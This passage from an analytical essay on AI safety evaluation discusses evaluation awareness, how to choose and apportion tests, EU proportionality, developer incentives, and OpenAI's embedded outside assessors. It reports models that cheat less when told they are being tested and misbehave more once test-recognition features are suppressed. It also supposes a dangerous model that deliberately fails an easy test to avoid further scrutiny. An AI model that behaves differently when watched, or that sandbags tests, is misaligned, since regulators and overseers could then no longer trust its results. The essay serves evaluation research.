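Tests have already shown large effects of this kind. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a test that tempted a model to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. A drop like Fable 5.2's would put the tempting opportunity near the 80 percent row of the table. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low cheating rate on obvious traps may not carry over to real work. The author produced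 the results in a couple of days and describes them as very tentative.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses a more direct intervention from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that the model had behaved better because it recognized the tests, although altering a model's internal activity could also disrupt its behavior in other ways.

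Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated what the test measured. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the correct or incorrect objective shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions.

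This may help explain the much larger effect on Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned behavior, which hinted at the objective. It also means evaluators can't correct for awareness by assuming every score is too good. In the release example, if confusion about the test's purpose raised the flag rate for harmless models from 1 to 22 percent, a flag would no longer justify withholding the model, and the VOI would fall to zero.

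More realistic tests may reduce the problem without removing it. OpenAI's researchers set out to check whether models are less aware of being tested in deployment simulations than in handcrafted tests. A commenter in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* observed that models mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this seems to happen in real use as well as in simulations.

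### Naming the decision before building the test

Evaluators can avoid some worthless tests by deciding beforehand how they will use the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends identifying the decision first, then the threats that bear on it, the capabilities an attacker would need, and the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. In the paper's example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of a system that might help people attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only about software developers who already work at these sites. Testing whether the system can write ordinary programs or find public information about the target would add little, because these insiders can already do both. A better test is whether the system can help them move between computers on the network undetected.

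Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold when they design the test, before there is a result to argue over. The threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, closely connected to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. This procedure supplies much of what a VOI calculation needs, but without probabilities or utilities. The threshold is a level of ability, whereas the action threshold in the release example is a probability of harm. A level of ability is easier to check, but setting it still requires a judgment about acceptable risk. The guidelines are practitioners' advice, and Gekker and colleagues say that experiments to validate them would be valuable.

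A regulator also has to decide how much testing it can fairly demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider this question for the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. Under EU law, a required evaluation must be suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly more burdensome than its benefits justify.

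Mougan and colleagues judge an evaluation's informational value by whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. Because one evaluation may be more realistic while another gives more reliable results, they reject any single metric and call for a set of measures combined with judgment about which differences matter.

A regulator with one decision to make and agreed probabilities and utilities could compare tests by VOI alone, but regulators rarely have these. Without them, a regulator can be certain that one test is at least as useful as another only if the first ranks above the second in Blackwell's order, which leaves most pairs of tests unranked. EIG would give every test a score, but as the quirk probe showed, the highest-scoring test may provide little information about the risk being assessed.

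The article suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Its example is a model that might help attackers find unknown weaknesses in software. The cheapest of three tests, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the code segments that contain the weakness. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. If the model succeeds, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to the work of real security experts, or CyberGym, which covers more weaknesses and appears to be the most expensive.

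Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of models are dangerous, and that dangerous models pass the easy test 95 percent of the time while other models pass it 50 percent of the time. A failure lowers the probability of danger to 2 percent, and a pass raises it to 32 percent. A regulator whose threshold is a 10 percent probability of danger could stop after a failure and would need the expensive tests for only 59 percent of models. The calculation assumes that models try their best. A dangerous model that recognized the test and failed deliberately would avoid all further scrutiny.

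### Who chooses the tests

A developer that loses money when it delays a release has a reason to prefer tests that are unlikely to delay it. Choosing tests by VOI or EIG does not remove this incentive. VOI calculated with the developer's utilities can be zero for a test that a regulator would value. A developer that ranked tests by EIG could publish a long and informative account of a model's behavior without running any test that might stop the release.

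OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it doesn't run only tests its models are sure to pass. But one blocked release can't show which other tests the company chose not to run. It's also unclear whether sycophancy tests were missing in 2025 because of an oversight or a reluctance to look for the problem. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for its decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

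Setting standards in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

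OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. Still, a competitor's release could change OpenAI's decision about a model without any new evidence about that model. A fixed standard also gives little protection if the developer can meet it with a weak test, so an advance commitment should specify the tests as well as the limit.

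Outside assessors can address the choice of tests more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. METR is to set its own priorities, which is the clearest answer to the objection that the developer chooses every question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to undermine the systems that align and control them, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

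Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment and controls the content of its report. However, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings, so results about these models can still affect a decision if the committee acts on them.

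A decision-maker who sees only part of the evidence can be worse off than one who sees none, as the example of repeating a test until the model passed showed. Transluce's terms reduce that danger for the public because Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders usually lack the private conversations that deployment simulation requires, so the developer keeps control of some of the most informative evidence.

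Critics say the access falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and its choice of assessors but agrees it doesn't meet the pledge. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's warning that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might prevent a definite finding.

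In the release example, such limits could change the regulator's decision. Suppose an assessor with full access would flag 40 percent of harmful models, one with restricted access would flag only 10 percent, and both would wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones. If the prior probability of harm is 5 percent, a clean report from the first assessor would lower it to 3.1 percent, but a clean report from the second would lower it only to 4.6 percent. A regulator with a threshold of 4 percent should still withhold the model after the second report.
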